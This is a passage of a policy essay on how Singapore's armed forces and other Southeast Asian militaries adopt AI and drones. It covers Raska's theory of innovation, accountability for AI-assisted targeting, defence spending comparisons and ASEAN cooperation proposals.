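Ukrainian crews soon find out whether an idea works, because the enemy reacts. They also accept risks that no peacetime army would impose on conscripts. If an SAF platoon modifies a drone and it injures a recruit, commanders will face an inquiry and angry parents, and the next platoon will probably not modify its drones. Raska acknowledges that Singapore lacks Ukraine's "wartime improvisational character", but he says little about what could replace the pressure of war.

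The training of American fighter pilots half a century ago is a more suitable precedent, which Raska described in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note for GC REAIM. Over Vietnam, American pilots had missiles such as the Sparrow, which succeeded less than 12% of the time. The US Navy set up its Top Gun school in 1969 to give pilots realistic practice, and their performance improved greatly. The US Air Force started its Red Flag exercises in 1975, after the war. Both services drew on combat experience, but Red Flag shows that a force can make demanding practice routine in peacetime.

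Chan wants two-sided exercises in which troops face opponents who think for themselves, and he told new commanders that doctrine "is not an amulet for success" in future operations, AsiaOne reported. Goh would go further and have specialist teams continuously attack systems while units use them. Such exercises could give Singapore's troops some of the feedback that Ukrainian crews get from the enemy. They would still need a sensible measure of success, because time saved and targets marked are easy to count but may have little to do with winning.

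Raska says that military innovation spreads through networks of creative practitioners and does not come from top-down directives, yet he asks the SAF's leaders to institutionalise it. The two positions are compatible if leaders create the opportunity and leave the ideas to others. A general can, for example, give a sergeant spare drones, a safe place to fly them and two free afternoons a week. Ukraine's units similarly depend on people above them to run the league table and distribute the supplies. American commanders likewise founded Top Gun and Red Flag.

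Leaders also have to decide whether and when to make a good idea standard across the force. Ten battalions that each write their own targeting software may all improve but lose the ability to exchange data, which Raska considers central to modern warfare. But if headquarters imposes a single version too early, the experiments stop. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong stressed the first danger in April 2026, when he said that integrating new capabilities across domains was more important than acquiring advanced platforms, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore must adapt to evolving warfare as global conflicts intensify* (2026). Raska does not say who should choose between competing versions, or when.

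Raska sets three conditions. Leaders must accept risk and reward people for experiments that fail safely. The SAF must work more closely with start-ups, universities and global technology companies, so that soldiers can revise their requirements while engineers are still building. The defence establishment must also invest in technologies that may well fail but would be valuable if they worked.

Singapore has made the most visible progress on the second condition. DSTA's new Horizon Tech Office introduces start-ups to potential military users, and DSTA's investment company, CapVista, funds some of them. In March 2025 the government announced two centres for uncrewed vehicles, one in the air force and one in the army, and a group to counter drones (Devaraj, 2025, *Singapore Armed Forces to deepen investments in drones, weapons against new threats*). The SAF has since created the Drone Acceleration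 and Rapid Equipping (DARE) group to bring commercial drones into service quickly. Raska wrote only that DARE "may reflect a step" towards what he wants. His caution is sensible, because DARE could buy drones quickly without changing how the SAF fights.

Progress on accepting risk is harder to see. Lee asked DSTA to tolerate a messier process, and Chan urges commanders to keep revising their standard procedures, but speeches are weak evidence of change. Better evidence would be an officer who ran a failed experiment and still got promoted. The SAF keeps some projects secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much it puts into risky investments. Chan told Parliament that projects under discussion in 2000 were only now coming to fruition, which suggests patience with long research, but Raska is also asking for quick experiments.

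### Who answers for the machine

Units that experiment more freely with AI have a greater need for rules on what a machine may do without human approval. *Israeli Forces Display Power of AI, but it is a Double-edged Sword* (2024) addresses this problem. On 13 April 2024, Israel and its partners intercepted more than 300 Iranian drones and missiles, and algorithms helped Israel's air defences track them and assign interceptors. Raska contrasted this success with reports by two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Israel's military had used an AI database called Lavender to pick bombing targets in Gaza with minimal human oversight. The military denied this and said that Lavender only cross-referenced intelligence about members of terrorist organisations.

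Raska did not try to settle the dispute, but he concluded that armed forces need human oversight and should be able to explain why a system made a recommendation. The two cases need different kinds of oversight. Against a missile that is seconds away, people can do little more than set the rules in advance. Someone choosing a building to bomb usually has more time, so doctrine can require an officer to check the evidence, set how long the check must take, and protect an officer who refuses to approve the target. An officer who approves each target after a few seconds is hardly supervising the process.

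Faster software will make such checks harder. In *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (January 2025), Raska started from the work of John Boyd, an American air force colonel who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the side that does this faster and better gains the advantage. Raska expects AI to run much of the cycle at machine speed within two decades. He asked whether the developer, the commander or the government that authorised a system's use would be responsible if it mistook civilians for a threat. He called for clear accountability but did not say which of the three should be responsible.

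Boyd thought the most important step was orientation, in which people work out what is happening. Raska warns in his April 2025 policy note that armed forces may hand this step to algorithms they cannot inspect. Commanders would then see events only through several AI systems of varying reliability, a condition he calls the "digital fog of war". He recommends that armed forces teach officers to question such systems, define who is responsible at every step, test the software against deliberate deception and make sure commanders can overrule it.

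The SAF already has reason to act on this advice because, according to Raska, it is testing and gradually deploying a command system that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options for commanders to choose from. As units become smaller, some users of such tools may be conscripts of about 20, who would need confidence as well as knowledge to overrule a computer in front of their superiors.

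Singapore officially favours human responsibility for military AI. In 2023 it endorsed two international statements on the responsible military use of AI, neither of which is a treaty. In September 2025 a speaker for Singapore said, "Autonomous does not mean unaccountable," in a text published by MINDEF (2025). In July 2026 Joseph Leong, the ministry's top civil servant, described technology as increasingly "an actor in its own right", according to MINDEF (2026). If he is right, armed forces will need more precise rules about which person is responsible for what the technology does.

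Exercises are the easiest place to combine faster experiments with stronger accountability, because officers can practise overruling software and find its faults before it harms anyone. At Exercise Forging Sabre in 2025, a small team of air force engineers wrote software updates as operational needs changed. Recording each version and who approved it would probably have taken them little time.

The conflict is sharper when software helps to choose real targets. A test shows how one version of a program behaves, so the result may no longer hold if a unit rewrites the program overnight. Raska wants front-line units to modify their tools quickly and commanders to be able to audit them, but he does not say how much retesting a change should require. The SAF could let units freely alter route planning or video displays, but require any change to target identification or weapon matching to pass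 a fixed set of tests and be approved by a named officer. Practice in peacetime would make those tests quicker, though an opponent who skipped them would still be faster.

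## Why capacity differs across Southeast Asia's armed forces

The SAF has engineers who can rewrite its programs, so it can debate how much retesting a rewritten program needs. Indonesia and Malaysia are still looking for enough such engineers. Raska's theory ought to explain this difference, since it holds that success depends on funding, expertise and institutional agility, but he has almost never applied it to Southeast Asian forces outside Singapore.

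RSIS's *Dr Michael Raska* lists more than a hundred publications, only one of which has Southeast Asia in its title. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Asian Armies* describes a book project in which he compares selected East Asian militaries, partly to benefit Singapore's policymakers. In his 2022 chapter on the AI wave, Raska named only one Southeast Asian state, Singapore.

The one regional work is *Cybersecurity in Southeast Asia*, a short paper Raska wrote with an RSIS colleague, Benjamin Ang. Raska and Ang (2018) argued that many governments in the region lacked a strategic mindset and proper oversight of cybersecurity. The police might handle cybercrime, the interior ministry critical infrastructure, the telecommunications ministry data breaches and the military cyber conflict, with little or no coordination. As a result, governments often invested far too little. Skilled people were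 scarce, and mistrust limited the sharing of threat intelligence. For East Asia as a whole, they expected cyber capabilities to vary with economic development, defence budgets and technology, but also with strategic culture and doctrine.

These causes are much the same as those in Raska's general theory. However, the paper is largely about civilian cybersecurity, and much of its detail on individual countries comes from the consultancy A.T. Kearney and press reports. It suggests what to look for in military AI but offers no evidence about it. That evidence has to come from other analysts and from officials.

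### What a purchase leaves out

Capacity is the ability to obtain, use, maintain and adapt a system, so a purchase proves only that a force can obtain one.

In October 2025 Indonesia's military, the TNI, displayed much of its equipment for its 80th anniversary. It was starting to operate its first Anka drones and had received components of its first KHAN ballistic missile, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's defense future lies in interoperability* (2025). Both are Turkish. To use an Anka against smugglers, the TNI needs crews who can fly it after the Turkish instructors have gone home, mechanics with spare parts, and a way to send the video to a patrol ship that may come from another country and use a different data system. If the smugglers change their boats, an engineer may have to retrain the software that recognises them.

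Small Wars Journal's *Indonesia's Haphazard Military Acquisitions Risks its Global Ambitions* (2025) criticised Indonesia's habit of buying from many makers, and mentioned a possible purchase of the BrahMos missile, which India and Russia developed together. The habit is sensible in one respect, because a country with several suppliers is harder for any one of them to pressure, but it makes more work for the people who have to connect the equipment.

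### What the spending figures show

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes comparable figures for military spending. The Philippines is not among the 40 biggest spenders of 2025 (SIPRI, 2026), so it spent at most $6.4 billion, the amount spent by the country in 40th place. *Indonesia's defense acquisition strategy*, by Matthews, Maharani and colleagues, gives the strength of Indonesia's armed forces as 395,500. The website profile *Singapore Military Forces* gives 59,000 for Singapore in 2020, but the figure is old and the source is not very authoritative. The Philippine row assumes about 145,000 active personnel and an economy of about $490 billion.

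| Country | Military spending, 2025 | Share of GDP | Active personnel | Spending per active member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $17.4 billion | 3.0% | 59,000 | about $295,000 |
| Indonesia | $15.0 billion | 1.0% | 395,500 | about $38,000 |
| Philippines | at most $6.4 billion | at most about 1.3% | about 145,000 | at most about $44,000 |

Indonesia spends almost as much as Singapore but has nearly seven times as many people in uniform to pay, house and equip. The last column exaggerates Singapore's lead, because the SAF also trains and equips a large reserve, but half the Singaporean figure is still almost four times Indonesia's. Lower wages reduce what Indonesia pays for each soldier, but not the price of an imported drone or AI chip.

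Southeast Asian countries spend less of their GDP on defence, on average, than the 2 to 3% that writers on the region often cite. The International Institute for Strategic Studies found an average of 1.5% in 2024 for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, with little change over the past decade, as reported in The Jakarta Post's *Asia buys more weapons as security outlook darkens* (2025). *Bridging the Gap* (Pertiwi, 2026) cites an average of 1.96% for the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher in Singapore, gives the 2 to 3% range in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5* (2025). That range fits Singapore and Vietnam, which spent 2.2% in 2025, but it is too high for the Philippines and at least double Indonesia's figure.

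As with Singapore's budget, these totals don't separate out spending on AI. The same six states spent $10.5 billion on procurement, research and development in 2024, but that sum includes ships, aircraft and missiles as well as software. A ministry could double its AI budget without visibly changing the total, or raise the total steeply without buying any AI. This matters now because budgets are growing fast. SIPRI found that spending rose in real terms by 28% in Indonesia and 27% in Vietnam in 2025.

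### Indonesia

Indonesia's way of paying for weapons is itself a handicap in adopting AI. Matthews and colleagues describe a force whose ambitions exceed its budget, so it relies on loans from foreign contractors and banks, export credits and countertrade, in which the seller accepts goods or other business as part of the deal. Such finance suits the purchase of a frigate or a squadron of aircraft, but it is much harder to borrow from a foreign shipyard to pay Indonesian programmers for the next ten years, which is the kind of spending AI needs. The government does want to develop more of its own technology. According to RSIS (May 2026), the Indonesian Defence University has developed a very small satellite, and officials have discussed a national science and engineering strategy with industry.

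Indonesia's defence ministry is wary of AI in weapons. Its spokesman, Brigadier General Frega Wenas Inkiriwang, told Antara News in December 2024 that AI was not entirely reliable and had not always hit the right targets in recent wars. "We do not want to be reckless," he said. The title of Ario Bimo and Jatmiko's *A careful walk on thin ice* (2025), a study of Indonesian defence AI for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg, fits that attitude. This caution is sensible if the ministry uses the time to test systems and train people, because otherwise the armed forces will know no more about AI when they eventually buy it.

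The TNI's commander, General Agus Subiyanto, seemed readier to move a month later. Antara News (2025) reported that he announced a plan to modernise doctrine because soldiers can now use AI-powered drones to chase or kill targets, and that he wanted to recruit civilians into the military's cyber unit. Starting with doctrine is promising, since he expected it to guide what the TNI buys. But a commentator had already called for AI guidelines and changes to doctrine in The Jakarta Post's *Is the Indonesian Military ready for AI integration?* (2023), and 14 months later Agus was still describing a plan.

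Some Indonesian politicians would rather copy Singapore's organisation. After Singapore created its digital service in 2022, they proposed a cyber force alongside the army, navy and air force. Former president Joko Widodo backed the idea, though one supporter pointed out that it would require a constitutional amendment. His successor, Prabowo Subianto, has shown little interest. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's cyber force debate misses the real battle* (2025) argued that the shortage of talent is more urgent. That is persuasive, because Singapore spent a decade building up specialists before it created its service, and a country that created the service first would have too few people to staff it.

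### Malaysia

Malaysia's defence budget is at most a little over a third of Singapore's by SIPRI's ranking, but its most distinctive problem is that nobody has settled which institution should do what. *Security by Algorithm?*, a June 2026 Stratsea article, describes cyber and AI skills scattered across several institutions, most of them civilian. The armed forces launched a Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Division in 2020, based on units dating back to 1993, but its place in the system is still unclear, and official sources use inconsistent names for these capabilities.

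The consequences are easiest to see at sea, where the coast guard, the police and the navy have overlapping duties. If software flags a trawler that has switched off its transponder near a gas platform, the coast guard may have the radar track, the police a file on the owner, and the navy the only ship nearby. The software can combine the evidence only if all three agencies supply their data, and someone must then decide which agency should stop the trawler. Better software does not resolve that question, and it may make matters worse if officers start to treat its ranking of threats as a decision their agencies never agreed on.

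Raska and Ang reported in 2018 that observers considered Malaysia one of ASEAN's most progressive members on cybersecurity, partly because it had a national coordinating agency. Evidently this civilian agency was not enough to organise the military side. A separate digital service like Singapore's would not fully solve the problem either, because the coast guard and police would remain outside it. According to Stratsea, the existing arrangement may work well enough for law enforcement, but problems arise when civilian data has to reach military commanders in a crisis.

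Stratsea reports that the defence sector also has few cyber and AI specialists and that civilian technology companies compete hard for them. It expects AI to spread gradually, mostly to combine information and rank threats. In September 2025 the defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, launched a review of defence policy and stressed that the armed forces needed AI tools, according to Sinar Daily's *AI in the Battlefield*. Deciding which agency should run these tools may be harder than buying them.

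### The Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam

The Philippines has an urgent reason to improve its surveillance at sea, where it has a territorial dispute with China. In Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *SIPRI global military spending rise continues*, SIPRI researcher Diego Lopes da Silva attributes the country's higher military spending to regional tensions and doubts about American support. At a meeting of ASEAN defence institutes in August 2025, Christine Lisette Castillo of the Philippines' National Defense College included maritime surveillance, training and work with private technology companies among her priorities for regional cooperation on AI (NADI, *Chairman's Report*, 2025). She also emphasised teaching soldiers to think critically about AI, which suggests that she sees shortages beyond equipment.

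Thailand has at least one civilian source of talent in CMKL University, which specialises in AI. At the same meeting, Colonel Piyaphan Phanwiroj listed disaster relief, border surveillance and military education as uses for AI, and he wanted to teach AI literacy throughout the country's defence institutions. These are plans and give little indication of what Thai units can do today.

Vietnam comes closest to Singapore in the share of GDP it spends on defence. Raska and Ang reported that it set up a military Cyber Command in 2018 and had a 10,000-strong unit to counter "wrong" views on the internet, but monitoring online opinion does little to prepare a force to link a coastal radar to a missile battery. Vietnam also takes part in relatively few combined exercises, according to the Lowy Institute's *Southeast Asia's evolving defence partnerships*, so its officers have fewer chances to compare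 their methods with those of foreign forces.

### Armies that look inward

The Vietnamese unit suggests that differences in capacity are not explained by budgets alone. Several Southeast Asian armies have spent much of their history controlling their own territory, and they organised themselves for that task.

Indonesia is the clearest case. Under President Suharto's New Order, which ended in 1998, the "dual function" doctrine gave the military a role in government, the economy and society as well as in defence. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's defense overstretch dilemma* (2025) argues that this legacy still spreads the armed forces (TNI) too thinly, because the country's doctrine of total defence also commits them to many tasks outside war. Parliament added to those tasks in March 2025 with a law that extended the military's mandate to cybersecurity and other areas beyond defence, according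 to the Hoover Institution. A May 2025 RSIS commentary described the military's growing civilian role as a continuation of policy under the previous president.

An army with these duties needs soldiers in many districts and officers who know local politicians. It will tend to promote people who are good at that work, so an officer who wants to spend three years connecting sensors to ships may have a better career elsewhere. The wider mandate could strengthen the TNI's case for hiring specialists by giving it a formal role in cybersecurity, but they might then work on domestic networks instead of the TNI's own weapons.

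An army focused on internal security can still adopt AI, but software that recognises faces, tracks phones or sorts social media posts may be more useful to it than software that guides missiles. Piyaphan's list for Thailand included tracking insurgents and smugglers. Two forces with equally good engineers may therefore develop different abilities. A ranking based on readiness for conventional war would leave out what the internal security force does well and the danger this poses to citizens.

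### Doctrine that arrives with the equipment

Imported systems reflect their makers' assumptions about war. A drone's control software may be designed for a force in which one headquarters sees all the video and a satellite link is always available. A target-recognition program may recognize dozens of types of tank but no wooden fishing boats. The buyer can change its own methods to suit the machine or pay to have the machine changed, which requires engineers and usually the maker's consent.

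A force that buys systems from several countries gets systems designed under different assumptions. Gomez warns that autonomous systems from different suppliers may behave unpredictably when they interact, especially if the buyer knows little about how the suppliers designed them. Commercial products make this harder because their developers may have had quite different goals from an armed force. Stratsea raises similar questions about Malaysia's work with Turkish companies, which speeds up development but may leave the country with systems that do not work together or that it cannot support alone.

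Borrowed doctrine can be better than none. A force that has never operated large drones learns a great deal from a supplier's instructors, and it can depart from their methods once it has enough experience to know why it wants to. The partnership that Indonesia and the United States announced in April 2026 combines modernisation with military education, training and exercises. The two countries will also consider developing autonomous and underwater systems together (RSIS, June 2026), which could give Indonesian engineers a say in a system's design. Because the governments have not yet committed to joint development, training may well do more for capacity in the next few years.

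### Can cheap drones close the gap?

This explanation may give too much weight to ministries and budgets. Small drones are cheap, anyone can download a capable AI model, and Raska himself suggested in 2021 that less-developed militaries could gain an edge by choosing particular tools. The best regional evidence comes from Myanmar. Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that both insurgents and the government there fight with uncrewed vehicles and algorithms. The insurgents have no procurement agency and nothing like a state's defence budget.

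The insurgents' example counts against one part of Raska's theory, because they succeeded without the sizeable research base he lists among the conditions for success. It supports another part, because the insurgents, like Ukraine's drone crews, have to adapt under fire. Peacetime armies in Jakarta or Manila can buy the same drones, but they don't face that pressure. The insurgents' opponents also acquired the technology. When both sides have cheap drones, the side that adapts faster or can afford more of them gains the advantage.

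The war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how quickly drones have become normal in conflicts between states. Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman recounted in RSIS's *AI in Defence* that both sides used swarms and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, to strike across the border and overwhelm air defences. Such weapons let a poorer force threaten a richer neighbour more cheaply than before, but it also has to protect its own bases against them, which requires radars, jammers and trained crews.

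Geography limits the benefit further. A small battery-powered drone is excellent for looking over the next ridge in Myanmar but of little use for watching the seas around Indonesia's thousands of islands. That takes long-range aircraft, satellites or large drones, and a network to carry their data. Gomez adds that cheaper AI models such as China's DeepSeek do not remove the need for expertise in computing and data. The Lowy Institute has published a forecast that ASEAN's militaries will remain behind stronger powers in autonomous systems for years. Cheap technology can give poorer forces better reconnaissance and short-range strikes quite soon, particularly on land. It will help much less with tasks that require many agencies and machines to work together, which is where Singapore is strongest.

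### What ASEAN can do

In February 2025, ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in Penang. They called on members to develop "collective AI knowledge and capacity" through existing bodies, including a network of military cyber units and a cybersecurity information centre. They also encouraged the expert groups in which ASEAN works with outside partners to bring AI into their activities.

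Faizal suggests a maritime training exercise in which officers use AI to predict a vessel's intentions and try out sea drones on patrol. A navy that owns neither the AI nor the drones could still learn how often such predictions are wrong and what data they need. He also proposes that countries notify each other before flying drones near maritime borders and agree on a minimum level of human oversight. These rules might reduce the risk of a clash over a misunderstood drone, though they would not make the weaker forces more capable.

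The defence institutes that met in Thailand that August went further. Siti Nurnabilah Haji Abd Rahman of Brunei proposed a consortium that would pool money, experts and infrastructure for joint research. Of the proposals at the meeting, hers would address the capacity gap most directly. An Indonesian general wanted a permanent working group and shared data platforms. Brigadier General Win Bo of Myanmar pointed out that ASEAN had no joint military AI programme and no defence research institute devoted to it. The institutes can only advise ministers, and ASEAN decides by consensus, so one reluctant member can hold up a plan.

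Trust is the harder obstacle, because useful maritime software needs records of real ships and patrols, which countries with overlapping claims at sea have reason to keep from each other. Raska and Ang had found the same reluctance to share information about cyber threats. ASEAN members may be just as unwilling to accept limits on military AI. An analyst in Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025) doubted that they would agree to restrictions that reduced their options against rivals. ASEAN issued a guide to the ethics of civilian AI in 2024 but had not begun a military equivalent when ISIS Malaysia published *Military AI governance amid geopolitical rivalry*.

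Bilateral deals such as Indonesia's with the United States can move faster because only two governments must agree, but they may widen the gap between ASEAN members with generous partners and those without. Neither bilateral nor ASEAN cooperation can settle which Malaysian agency should act on a warning or get the TNI to promote its programmers. An officer who learns to question an AI system at an ASEAN exercise will help her own force only if it then gives her a job that uses that skill.
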